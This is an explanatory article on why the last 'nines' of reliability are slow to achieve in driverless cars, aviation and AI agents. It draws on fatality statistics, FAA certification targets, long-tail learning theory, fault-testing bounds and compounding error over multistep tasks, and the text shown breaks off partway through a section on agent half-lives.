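# Why the last nines of reliability take so long in driving, medicine and other safety-critical tasks

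## What a nine of reliability is, and how many a task needs

Reliability, in engineering, is the probability that a system does its job correctly over a stated amount of use. Aircraft, power stations, medical devices and driverless cars need success rates so close to 100 percent that important differences are easy to miss. A system that succeeds 99.99 percent of the time fails a hundred times as often as one that succeeds 99.9999 percent of the time. Engineers therefore count the nines. A success rate of 99.9 percent is three nines, and each further nine means a tenfold cut in the failure rate. People now also count nines when discussing artificial intelligence (AI), because an AI system can reach 90 percent on a task and still be years away from the level at which anyone would let it work alone, as has happened most famously with driverless cars.

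### Failure rates and what goes into them

A failure rate is the number of failures of a stated severity divided by the exposure. Exposure is the amount of use over which somebody counted those failures, in miles, hours, patients, tasks or steps. A dispensing machine that hands out 3 wrong drugs in 30,000 prescriptions has a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per prescription. If f is the failure rate, the number of nines n is

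n = −log10(f)

so a failure rate of 0.1 gives one nine and a failure rate of 0.0001 gives four. The count need not be whole: 99.5 percent success is 2.3 nines.

The definition has to include severity because the same activity has a different rate for each kind of failure. *The March of Nines*, a post by the technology writer Kevin Kelly on his blog The Technium, puts American drivers at about one injury collision per million miles and one death per 100 million miles, which is six nines for injuries and eight for deaths. Anyone who claims "human-level reliability" for a machine therefore has to say which kind of failure they mean, as well as the number of nines.

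The failure rate in a record is also only an estimate of the true rate. Suppose a system has run 100 times without failing. Its true failure rate could easily be 1 in 50, since a system with that rate would still complete 100 runs without a failure about 13 percent of the time. At a true rate of 3 in 100, the chance of that drops to just under 5 percent. So 3 in 100 is roughly the 95 percent confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the data at that level of confidence, and 100 runs without a failure support a claim of about one and a half nines.

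### The march of nines

Operators of computer services were counting nines long before the present interest in AI. They use them to measure availability, the share of time a service is up. Three nines of availability allow almost nine hours of downtime a year, four nines allow 53 minutes, and five nines allow a little over five minutes. Kelly writes that the better web hosts boast of five nines and hope for six, and that makers of silicon wafers have also worked for a long time to improve the purity of their crystals. Availability differs slightly from a failure rate because it depends on the total time lost, so one five-minute outage counts the same as three hundred one-second outages. That may be acceptable for a website, but not for a braking system, where each one-second failure could cause a crash.

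Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, recently popularized the phrase "march of nines" in AI. In October 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, asked him why driverless cars had taken a decade to get from impressive demonstrations to real service. Karpathy disputed the premise because he thought the job was nowhere near done. He also said the work had started much earlier, noting that Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself in 1986. Around 2014 he rode around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car that drove perfectly, and he thought then that the product was close.

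His explanation was that a demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has only the first nine, and that each further nine takes as much work as the one before. By that rule, a system at 90 percent has done only a fifth of the work towards five nines. This is a practitioner's rule of thumb, and Kelly reports a rival one, that each nine takes ten times as much work as the last.

Karpathy said that the "demo-to-product gap" is widest where failure has serious consequences, and that in many jobs it does not. The number of nines needed therefore depends on the task. Before anyone can work out that number, they have to choose the unit over which to measure reliability.

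### Nines per what?

In *Nines of safety* (2021), the mathematician Terence Tao proposed the nine as a general unit for risk. He warned that the number of nines is not absolute, because it falls as more people face the risk or face it for longer.

When failures are rare, a stretch of use k times as long carries about k times the risk, so the number of nines drops by log10(k). A round figure often used for human driving in the United States is 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. Safe Home Alabama's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* gives the first official estimate for 2024 as 1.20. That is a failure rate of 0.000000012 per mile, or 7.9 nines. A ten-mile trip has ten times the exposure, so it has one nine fewer, 6.9. An hour at 30 miles an hour covers thirty miles, which lowers the number to 6.4.

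The rate has since fallen. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, puts 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles and revises 2024 to 1.19. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a lower rate still, 1.02, for January to June 2026. That half-year rate is a little low as a guide to the full year, because American roads tend to be less deadly per mile early in the year. The quarterly table in NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* shows 0.99 for the first quarter of 2014 and 1.17 for the last, and the rate for the first half of 2025 was 1.05, compared with 1.10 for the full year. The full-year rate is therefore the better one to use from here on.

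Estimates differ even for the recent past. In *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, the National Safety Council, a non-profit, estimates 1.12, while NHTSA's figure for the same six months is 1.02.

| Deaths per 100 million miles | Nines per mile | Nines per ten-mile trip | Nines per hour at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 (2024, first estimate) | 7.92 | 6.92 | 6.44 |
| 1.10 (2025, NHTSA) | 7.96 | 6.96 | 6.48 |
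| 1.02 (first half of 2026, NHTSA) | 7.99 | 6.99 | 6.51 |
| 1.12 (first half of 2026, NSC) | 7.95 | 6.95 | 6.47 |

The number of nines hardly changes down a column. The fall from 1.20 to 1.10 adds only four hundredths of a nine, although at current traffic it means about 3,300 fewer deaths a year. Changing the unit, as each row does, lowers the count for the same drivers by one and a half nines. Two people who disagree about whether a machine has "six nines" or "eight nines" could easily just be using different units.

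The number of nines falls much further over longer exposures. A car that covers 10,000 miles a year has just under four nines per year against a death. The whole country drives about 3.3 trillion miles a year, and the same rate produced 36,640 deaths in 2025. Counting nines no longer makes sense at that scale.

Some people in the industry quote reliability figures without a unit. Russell Ong of iMerit, a company that labels data on unusual driving situations, told Tech Brew that executives wouldn't worry if 99.9 percent were enough, but that carmakers have learned they need "closer to 99.997%". That is a failure rate of 3 in 100,000. If the unit is a mile, the car fails about once every 33,000 miles. If it is an hour of driving at 30 miles an hour, the car fails about once every million miles. If it is a single decision by software that makes ten a second, the car fails about once an hour.

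Karpathy and Patel ran into the same difficulty with software. Patel roughly estimated that a human driver makes a mistake every 400,000 miles or every seven years, and suggested that a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs programs by itself) would be very hard to release if it had to go seven years without an error. His two figures match only for someone who drives about 57,000 miles a year. Patel then pointed out that a machine can produce seven years' worth of work in much less time. An agent that does a month of a programmer's work every day would finish seven years of work in twelve weeks, and a thousand copies running in parallel would finish it in about two hours. The failure rate per line of code would be the same, but the people dealing with the failures would see more of them each week.

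### How many nines are enough

The simplest answer comes from comparing what automation saves with what its failures cost. Let s be the saving each time a machine does the task in place of a person, and L the loss each time it fails. With a failure rate f per use, the average loss per use is f times L, and automation pays when

f × L < s

The break-even failure rate is therefore f* = s/L, and the number of nines required is log10(L/s).

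Suppose a system saves 1 dollar per use. If a failure costs 100 dollars, the system breaks even at a failure rate of 1 in 100, so 99 percent success, or two nines, is good enough. If a failure costs 10 million dollars, it breaks even at 1 in 10 million, which requires seven nines. The required reliability depends only on the ratio of the loss per failure to the saving per use, and each tenfold increase in that ratio adds one nine. Under Karpathy's rule that each nine takes the same amount of work, the task that needs seven nines takes three and a half times as much work as the one that needs two.

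This fits the distinction Karpathy draws within software. He exempts most "vibe coding", in which a person has a model write a program and accepts it with little checking, because a broken hobby project wastes only an evening. He groups production code with driving because one mistake in it can leak the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. He called the possible harm "almost unbounded". If so, L has no clear upper limit, and the formula sets no lower limit on the failure rate required.

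As it stands, the formula compares the machine with an alternative that never fails. If people fail at a rate h, with the same loss per failure, the machine breaks even at a higher failure rate, h + s/L. Suppose a driverless taxi saves 1 dollar a mile and the loss from a death is 10 million dollars. Then s/L is 1 death per 10 million miles. Human drivers cause about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, so the taxi would break even at roughly ten times the human death rate. No regulator would license a car that killed people that often.

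One problem is that the formula adds up savings and losses regardless of who gets them. The passenger and the taxi company share the dollar saved, but a pedestrian may bear the loss. The formula also treats every loss as one that later savings can offset. That is roughly true of a large insurer's financial losses. But a small firm that has its 10-million-dollar failure in the first month goes bankrupt before the savings come in, and savings can't make up for a death.

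An average failure rate also doesn't show whether failures happen together. If 10,000 cars run the same software, each could have an independent one-in-a-million chance of crashing on a given day, or there could be a one-in-a-million chance that a faulty update crashes all of them at once that day. The expected number of crashes is the same in both cases, and so is the formula's result. But 10,000 simultaneous crashes would be a national disaster, whereas ambulances can reach scattered accidents.

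The break-even rate is still useful for sorting tasks. It explains why 99 percent reliability is plenty for some and far too low for others, and it gives a first guess at the order of magnitude a task needs. It should be read as the minimum a purely commercial buyer would ask for. It also assumes that the buyer knows f, but a test record provides only an estimate with a confidence bound.

### Fixed targets

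Regulators of dangerous technologies often set a maximum failure rate for each grade of harm, without taking savings into account. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) collects such limits for buildings, tunnels and nuclear plants. It expresses them as log odds, log10(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of safety. When p is above 99 percent, the log odds almost exactly equal the number of nines.

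Civil aviation has the most famous reliability target. The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains how manufacturers can show that an airliner's systems are safe enough. It sorts "failure conditions" by their effect and sets a maximum average probability per flight hour for each class.

| Class of failure condition | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour, to the order of | Nines per flight hour |
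|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | 3 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 5 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | 1 in 10 million | 7 |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | 1 in 1 billion | 9 |

Each step up in severity requires two more nines. The break-even formula would give the same increase if each severity class were a hundred times as bad as the one below it, although the FAA doesn't put a price on any of them.

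The bottom row's figure of one per billion flight hours is a limit for a single catastrophic failure condition, though people often quote it as the rate at which airliners crash. In the 1960s the British aviation authority, working on the certification of Concorde, took the probability of a severe accident to be about one per million flight hours. It estimated that 10 percent of such accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems, which left those systems an allowance of one per 10 million hours. Checking that total across every possible hazard was impractical, so the authority assumed that an airplane has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the allowance, or one per billion hours.

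The one-in-a-billion figure therefore applies to a single condition that designers plan for, such as the loss of every flight control computer at once. By the British estimate, the remaining 90 percent of severe accidents had other causes, and the rule does not cover airframe strength or how the airplane stalls. The FAA states that these values are not goals or expectations for the accident rate.

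A calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough for the FAA. It also requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe, and it will not accept the calculation if experience indicates that the condition can occur. The FAA does let an analysis come out up to three times too high, or about half a nine short, and still count as "on the order of" one in a billion.

The FAA intends the number to describe a condition that nobody expects to see in the whole working life of an aircraft type. A fleet of 1,000 airplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours in all. A condition with a probability of exactly one in a billion per flight hour would have about a 9 percent chance of occurring at least once in that time. If all hundred conditions were at that limit, the fleet would suffer about nine catastrophes on average. The FAA has kept the values because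 fail-safe design, combined with this guidance, has produced a level of safety in service that it still finds acceptable.

Human driving's six and a half nines per hour count deaths from every cause, while aviation's nine nines cover only one failure condition out of a supposed hundred, so the gap between them doesn't show that flying is held to a standard hundreds of times stricter. It is fairer to compare driving with the British estimate for all severe accidents, one per million flight hours. That is six nines per hour, slightly worse than driving today. But an airliner covers perhaps 500 miles in that hour, so the same estimate comes to 8.7 nines per mile, comfortably better than driving. This comparison still counts an accident that can kill hundreds of people the same as a single death.

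## How rare situations slow both learning and repair

Karpathy thinks each nine takes the same amount of work, while Kelly reports a rule that each nine takes ten times as much work as the last. Either can be right, depending mostly on how often the different situations in a task occur. The work per nine can stay constant if a task has a few hundred kinds of situation, all fairly common, but can grow tenfold each time if it has a few common kinds and an endless list of rare ones. A one-line mathematical model shows why.

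### A system that fails on whatever it has not met

Suppose a driverless car meets many types of situation, such as a cyclist at dusk, a mattress in the fast lane or a horse on a roundabout. Each situation is of type i with probability p_i, and these probabilities add up to 1. The car trains on n examples drawn at random with the same probabilities. It handles a situation correctly if its training included at least one example of that type, and fails otherwise.

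The chance that all n examples miss type i is (1 − p_i)^n. The next situation causes a failure of type i if it belongs to that type, which has probability p_i, and if training has missed the type. Adding this up over all the types gives the expected failure rate:

f(n) = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n

In *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), Hutter studied this sum to find out why neural networks' errors fall so slowly as their training data grows. His learner is just a lookup table that stores every example. He notes that the statistician Anne Chao used an equivalent model in 1981 to estimate the chance of discovering a new species.

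After n training examples, most failures come from types of situation with a probability of around 1/n. Training has almost certainly covered the more common types, and much rarer types each add little to the failure rate because they hardly ever occur. After a million examples, a self-driving car fails mainly in one-in-a-million situations, and by the time it has learned those, its failures come from still rarer ones.

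In the simplest case, all m types are equally likely, and the sum is (1 − 1/m)^n, which is very close to e^(−n/m). Cutting it tenfold takes about 2.3m more examples (m times the natural logarithm of 10). With 1,000 types, each nine takes about 2,300 more examples, and the sixth takes no more than the first, which is Karpathy's rule.

Many real lists look more like the words in a book, where a few words are very common and most are rare. The standard description of such lists is a Zipf distribution, in which the probability of the i-th most common type is proportional to i^−(1+a). A smaller a means a heavier tail, so the rare types together make up a larger share of what occurs.

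A rough argument gives the failure rate for this case. After n examples the car has met most of the types with a probability above 1/n and few of those below it. The type with a probability of 1/n stands at about rank n^(1/(1+a)) in the list. The types beyond rank k have a total probability proportional to k^−a. Putting the one into the other gives

f(n) ∝ n^−b, with b = a/(1+a)

The failure rate now follows a power law, so each extra nine requires 10^(1/b) times as much data rather than a fixed amount more. The factor is 100 for a = 1, 1,000 for a = 0.5 and 100,000 for a = 0.25. Hutter also worked out the constants, which give the totals below.

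| Nines | Examples needed, 1,000 equally likely types | Examples needed, Zipf with a = 1 | Examples needed, Zipf with a = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,300 | 79 | 260,000 |
| 2 | 4,600 | 7,900 | 26 billion |
| 3 | 6,900 | 790,000 | 2.6 × 10^15 |
| 4 | 9,200 | 79 million | 2.6 × 10^20 |

With a = 1, the first nine takes very few demonstrations, far fewer than with 1,000 equally common types, because a handful of common types make up most of what happens. Someone who judged the two tasks by their first demonstrations would wrongly conclude that the a = 1 task is easier.

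Even with a lighter tail, an endless list of situation types makes each nine require much more data. If each type is half as likely as the one before it, the failure rate still falls only in proportion to 1/n, so each nine multiplies the total data needed by ten. This is close to the rival rule in Kelly's post. Hutter shows that the failure rate for an endless list can hardly fall faster than this, unless the probabilities shrink so fast that he calls the case unrealistic.

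Real lists are finite. When Hutter applied the model to the words of a real book, more than half of the different words occurred only once. The failure rate followed a power law reasonably well for a while, then fell faster because the training data had begun to cover even the rarest words. The list of driving situations could easily be so long that nobody will ever collect enough data to cover it.

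Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" for deep learning, since a lookup table can't generalize from one type to another. It is still a useful baseline, because researchers can relax its assumptions one at a time to see which ones the exponent b depends on.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Unlike the lookup table, which learns a type from a single example and never loses it, a real training method may treat a lone odd example as noise and fail to fit it. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, calculated how much this raises the error rate. He took 50,000 types, with the i-th having a frequency proportional to 1/i, and a training set of 50,000 examples. About 17 percent of the examples are then the only one of their type. A learner that doesn't fit those examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate, which is about 15 percent in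 his ten-class example.

Some examples that are the only one of their type in the data come from types so rare that the system will probably never encounter them again, so memorizing them is a waste. Others come from types that each make up about 1 in 50,000 cases but together account for a considerable share of future cases. The learner can't tell from a single example which kind it is, so it has to memorize them all.

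Feldman points to experiments with differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can influence a model. On a test of handwritten digits, accuracy was 98 percent with the limit and 99.2 percent without it. On house numbers, it was 82.7 percent with the limit and 92.8 percent without it. In both tests, the failure rate was about two and a half times as high with the limit, a loss of about 0.4 of a nine. Private training also adds random noise, so forgetting rare cases may not explain the whole loss. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* reports that later experiments on images and text have supported Feldman's account, but that memorizing can do harm when many labels are wrong. If Feldman is right, a carmaker that shrinks a model to fit a car's own computer should expect to lose accuracy mostly on rare situations,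 and the loss will barely show in an average score.

A real system may also need dozens of examples of a type before it handles that type well. In *Effective Frontiers*, Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) model learning as a frontier that moves down the list from common types to rare ones, where the system has learned the types above the frontier and fails on those below. They prove that requiring several examples per type doesn't change the exponent. A system that needs 50 examples per type needs about 50 times as much data for any given failure rate as one that needs a single example, but each further nine still multiplies the data needed by 100 when a = 1.

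Zou and colleagues derive a separate limit set by model size. If the number of types a model can hold grows in proportion to its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), the failure rate can fall no faster than size to the power −a. Each nine then needs a model ten times as large when a = 1, and 10,000 times as large when a = 0.25. Computing power imposes a similar limit, and the tightest of the three limits (data, model size and computing power) sets the failure rate. More data therefore doesn't help when a model is already too small to hold the types in its existing data.

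All these results treat the types as independent, so learning one doesn't help the system learn another. But situations share parts. A mattress in the road and a sofa in the road share the road and the need to steer around something. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, tested what happens when data has this structure. They generated artificial data from a grammar that starts with a class label and replaces each symbol with several smaller ones, level by level, until only a string of basic tokens remains. At one level, the frequencies of the replacement rules followed Zipf's law, so some rules were rare. They then trained deep networks to predict the label from the string.

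The error stayed high until the training set passed a certain size, then fell as n^(−a/(1+a)), the same rate as for Hutter's lookup table. That size grows very quickly with the depth of the grammar. With 100 symbols per level and 100 rules for each symbol, it is 10,000 examples for two levels and a million for three. Past that size, rare rules slowed improvement as much as they do for the lookup table, even though the networks could discover the shared structure.

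When the task was instead to predict the next token in a string, the exponent depended on how many symbols and rules the grammar had and how many smaller symbols replaced each one. The Zipf frequencies affected only the details of the curve. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) extended this to real text in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*. As its training data grows, a language model can use words from further back. They used two properties of the text to predict how fast the model's loss would fall: how quickly correlations between words fade with distance, and how quickly a longer context makes the next word easier to guess. They fitted no parameters to the learning curves, yet their predictions closely matched the results of small models trained on short stories and Wikipedia articles.

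A slow power law in a language model therefore doesn't prove that there is a heavy tail of rare types. Novikov (2026) similarly argues in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* that three distinct mechanisms produce curves of the same shape. A language model's loss also depends on the probability the model assigns to each next word, averaged over the text, and is not a count of failures. To find *a* for driving, researchers have to count situations on the road because they can't infer it from the scaling curves of language models.

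### Finding and fixing faults

Engineers also improve a system by running it, waiting for it to fail and repairing whatever went wrong. The mathematics is nearly identical. Suppose the software has N faults, and fault i causes λ_i failures per mile on average. Engineers repair each fault the first time it shows itself. After t miles of testing, the chance that fault i is still hidden is e^(−λ_i t), and the expected failure rate is

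f(t) = Σ λ_i e^(−λ_i t)

This is the same sum as earlier, but with miles instead of examples. Novikov notes that researchers studying debugging and repair established the link between rare situations and power-law curves before deep learning theorists rediscovered it.

At a NASA workshop, Philip Koopman, a driverless car safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, imagined a car that meets one unsafe surprise per million miles (*Software Risk and Autonomy*, 2018). Its makers test it for a billion miles, which he estimated is enough for about 25 round trips on every road in the world. How much they learn from the testing depends on how many types of surprise there are.

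If there are 100 types, each turns up once per 100 million miles, so each should occur about ten times during the test. The chance of missing a given type is e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000. The engineers almost certainly find all 100, and if their repairs work, the car is far safer.

Suppose a car has one surprise per million miles, and the surprises are of 100,000 equally common types. Each type turns up once per 100 billion miles, so a billion-mile test would expose only about 1 percent of them. After roughly a thousand successful repairs, the car would still have one surprise per 1.01 million miles.

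An engineer who knew only the overall failure rate could not tell the two cars apart at the start. The log of failures would soon let the engineer start to distinguish them, because with 100 types the same surprises keep coming back, while with 100,000 almost every failure is new. Since all the types are equally likely for each car, each nine takes the same amount of testing as the one before, which is 230 million miles with 100 types and 230 billion with 100,000. All drivers in the United States together take about 25 days to drive 230 billion miles, and no test fleet could come near that. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a blog post that accompanied Koopman's position paper on the subject, warns that a heavy tail of surprises could defeat a "drive/fail/fix" process altogether.

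In practice nobody knows the individual rates λ_i. But it is possible to say how bad things can be without them. A fault that causes failures very often adds nothing to the final failure rate, since testing will have found it, and one that almost never causes a failure adds almost nothing either. The worst fault lies between the two. Setting the derivative of λe^(−λt) to zero gives λ = 1/t, at which the term equals 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. With N faults, the expected failure rate after t miles can therefore be at most

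f(t) ≤ N/(et)

Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield, two British specialists in software reliability, published this bound in 1996. It needs only an estimate of how many faults there are. In Koopman's example with 100 types, it guarantees no more than one surprise per 27 million miles after the billion-mile test. The true rate is much lower because those types happen to be common enough for the test to catch. With 100,000 types, the bound is one surprise per 27,000 miles, which is worse than the car's rate before testing began. The bound would not fall below that original rate until the test had run for 37 billion miles.

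The bound falls in proportion to 1/t, so guaranteeing each additional nine takes ten times as much testing. This is true even when the number of faults is finite and the actual failure rate might be falling much faster. A developer who can't show that it is falling faster can guarantee only the slower improvement.

Ordinary software also has many faults that rarely cause failures. In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published an analysis of failures in nine of the company's large software products. About a third of the faults would each surface only about once in 5,000 years of use. Only around 2 percent would surface at least once in 50 years. IBM could detect the rarest faults because so many customers were running the same programs. One such fault hardly matters to a single customer, but a thousand of them would together cause that customer a failure about every five years.

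The sum and the bound both assume that a repair works and breaks nothing else. If only half of all repairs succeed, reaching a given failure rate takes twice as much testing, but the exponent stays the same. The effect is much worse if the system can forget what it has learned. In a version of Novikov's model, meeting an unmastered situation teaches the system to handle it with probability w, and meeting a mastered one makes it forget with probability u. The failure rate then levels off at u/(w+u). With w = 1 and u = 0.001, the system stays at about three nines however much data it gets. Koopman points out in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that retraining a driving system on a case it got wrong doesn't always fix the problem.

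### Does ambiguity make the tail worse?

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who work in the industry, argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026) that the true exponent is only half as large as the lookup model gives. They start from the fact that driving often has several right answers. A driver behind a slow truck can overtake or wait, but a recording contains only what that driver did. A network that learns by imitation therefore keeps receiving contradictory examples of ordinary situations, and they argue that this noise obscures the few examples it gets of rare ones.

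Suppose a rare type has probability p and training runs for T steps. Each time the type appears, it pushes the network's weights in the right direction, so the useful signal adds up to about pT. The contradictory lessons push at random, and random pushes partly cancel, so their total grows only as the square root of T. In a space of d dimensions, the part that interferes with a particular rare type is about √(T/d). The ratio of signal to noise is then

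pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td)

For the signal to stand out, this ratio has to reach about 1, so T must be at least about 1/(dp²). The lookup table needs only about 1/p examples. A type that is ten times rarer therefore takes a hundred times as long to learn, while the lookup table takes only ten times as long.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua write the Zipf power as z, which equals 1 + a, and get a failure rate that falls as T to the power −(z−1)/(2z). This exponent is half of Hutter's, so the factor by which T must grow for each additional nine is squared. For a = 1 it rises from 100 to 10,000, and for a = 0.25 from 100,000 to 10 billion.

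This result comes from a narrow construction. A network with one hidden layer learns by plain stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each example or small batch. Ninety percent of the examples belong to one common type, and each of these gets one of two labels with equal probability. The rare examples all have fixed labels. Error is measured as the total probability of the rare types that the network hasn't learned, which is at least comparable with Hutter's failure rate. But Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also compare their result with the slow improvement of large language models, which is usually measured by loss on the next word. Because these are different quantities, their similar exponents are weak evidence of a common cause.

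The argument about noise also has a gap. In the solution constructed for the network, the hidden units that recognize rare examples are switched off for common ones, so common examples don't update them. The contradictory lessons can therefore disturb those units only until the network has learned to separate common situations from rare ones. The appendix doesn't work out how long that takes, and if it happens early, most of the slowdown disappears.

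They overstate the obstacle by calling it a set of "fundamental information-theoretic limits". Each rare example in their construction has a fixed label, so a lookup table would learn it from one sighting, whatever happened with the common examples. The data contain the information, but the training method is slow to use it. Hutter also considered noisy labels and found that they add a separate error term but leave the Zipf exponent unchanged.

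Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz write on behalf of Mobileye, a company that sells driving systems. Their essay criticizes end-to-end imitation, in which one network learns to drive by copying human drivers, and closes by recommending Mobileye's own design as a way around the problem. This commercial interest doesn't make the mathematics wrong, but the result is best read as showing that one simple training method can be slower than the lookup table. It does not yet measure how driving systems learn.

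### Is each nine the same amount of work?

Karpathy told Patel that Tesla got through "maybe three nines or two nines" in his five years there, though he said he didn't really know the number. He also described the job as finding and patching pockets of behavior, the process that the sums above model.

If work means examples or test miles, his rule holds for a finite list of situation types that are roughly equally common. If the list has a heavy tail of rare types, the rule holds only at the very end, when only the rarest types remain. Before that, each nine takes several times as much work as everything before it.

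But Karpathy was mostly explaining why driverless cars took so many years, and his rule can hold in calendar time even with a heavy tail. If the amount of data grows tenfold every year, a nine that needs 100 times as much data takes two years, and so does the next one. With a = 0.25, each nine takes five years. Computing power and model size have to keep up too, or one of them becomes the limit. The data and computing power needed for each nine then rise steeply while the time stays constant, so the work could easily feel steady to someone inside a fast-growing company.

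Tesla's gain of two or three nines in five years fits this version if a is around 1 and the company's useful data grew between 10,000-fold and a million-fold. It does not fit a tail with a = 0.25 if the gain came from data alone, because two nines would then have needed 10 billion times as much data. Even starting from 1,000 miles, that would be about three years of all the driving in the United States. Tesla's engineers also improved the models during those years, which the lookup model leaves out, so the comparison can't determine a.

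The pace stays constant only while the exponential growth continues. Suppose a fleet has just stopped growing, and the data it has collected so far equals ten years of collection at its final size. With a = 1, the next nine needs 1,000 fleet-years of data in total, so it takes another 990 years.

Companies can do better by choosing which data to use. Cagnetta and Raventós cite 2022 work in which Sorscher and colleagues beat the power law by selecting which examples to train on. A fleet that sends back only its most unusual moments needs much less labeling and computing, but its cars still have to drive just as much to encounter those moments. Engineers can also invent situations for a simulator or a test track, but Koopman told the NASA workshop that this covers only what somebody has thought of.

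### Can general models handle what they have not met?

The best counterargument is that a capable system can handle some types of situation missing from its training. Patel argued to Karpathy that much of the decade went into giving cars robust perception and some common sense, and that large language models and vision-language models (which take in images as well as text) now provide both without that work. If someone is waving at traffic from the roadside, the model will have some idea of what to do without having trained on that scene. Taking AI into a new field would then be more like taking a working driverless car to a new city than like starting over. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of the work these models save, since language models are still fallible and have many gaps.

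The model can accommodate this. Let g be the share of unmet situations that the system handles correctly anyway. The failure rate becomes

(1 − g) f(n)

If g is 0.9 and stays there, the system is one nine better at every stage. This one-time gain could save years, but with a = 1, the next nine still takes 100 times as much data. Common sense reduces that factor only if g keeps rising with experience, so that the system gets steadily better at guessing what it hasn't seen. If 1 − g fell as 1/√n, for example, the factor per nine would drop from 100 to 10.

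*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) gives some reason to think that g could rise. It argues that memorizing rare examples can help a network handle new combinations of their features. A system that knows 1,000 features separately could then deal with about 500,000 pairs, most of which it has never met, and each new feature would add about another thousand pairs. But the deep networks that Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart trained could also exploit shared structure, and they still improved at the lookup table's rate in the classification task. The networks were held back by having to learn the rare parts themselves, not by new combinations of known parts, and they usually failed on a string with even one unfamiliar part.

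Koopman's recent essay is the most skeptical about driving. He accepts that many edge cases are just new combinations of ordinary things, but he thinks this makes them harder. Any decent training set includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but the right behavior depends on how they relate. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If a construction worker is holding up the sign on a loose pole, the car should wait until the worker turns it around. Koopman adds that human drivers also meet things they have never seen, but they generally manage because they understand the world well enough to extrapolate, or at least to notice that something is wrong and slow down. He thinks machine learning lacks this common sense and imitates it unevenly at best. He expects that catching enough edge cases to make the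 remaining risk acceptable is "easily a decade away", if it can be done at all.

That is the judgment of an experienced engineer reading the news about robotaxis, and he doesn't measure g. The grammar experiments measure how errors fall as training data grows, but on artificial strings. None of these works runs a direct test for driving, which would keep some types of road situation out of training and check whether the failure rate on them continues to fall as the system learns more of the others.

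## How small error rates add up over long tasks and repeated runs

Rare situations are one reason a system falls short of the reliability a job needs. Another is that most jobs have many steps. Suppose a task has n steps, all of which must go right, and each goes right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of finishing the task is

p^n

If a system completes each step correctly 99 percent of the time, it finishes a 10-step task 90 percent of the time, a 100-step task 37 percent of the time, and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 tries. To finish 100 steps 99 percent of the time, it needs a success rate of 0.99^(1/100) per step, or about 99.99 percent.

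The formula p^n holds only if steps fail independently, and often they don't. A programmer who builds on an early bug makes more mistakes later, so long tasks fail more often than p^n predicts. Failures can also be concentrated in a few tasks. If every step fails in 1 percent of tasks and no step fails in the rest, 1 percent of steps fail overall, but 99 percent of tasks succeed however long they are.

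### Steps that can be redone

The formula also assumes that one bad step ruins the task. Suppose instead that a check catches a bad step with probability c, and the system then redoes that step once. If each attempt fails with probability f, the step stays wrong with probability

f(1 − c) + cf²

The first term covers errors the check misses, and the second covers steps that fail twice. With f = 0.01 and c = 0.9, the total error rate is about 0.0011 per step, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent. A perfect check would raise it to 99 percent.

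More retries would hardly help at c = 0.9, since nearly all the remaining failures are errors that the check missed. Retrying also works only if the second attempt doesn't repeat the first one's mistake, and a system that misread the instructions will probably misread them again. Redoing a step doesn't help if the first attempt has already caused harm, for example by paying a refund to the wrong customer.

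### A half-life for AI agents

Few real tasks come neatly divided into steps. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a version of the argument that doesn't need them, for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used results that the research organization METR had collected on 170 tasks, mostly in software, together with the time each task takes a person. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counting the minutes a person would need. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. It makes success decay exponentially, like a radioactive element:

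S(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

Here T is the agent's half-life, the length of task it completes half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing a day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work. The length of task it can do at success rate p is

t = T × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

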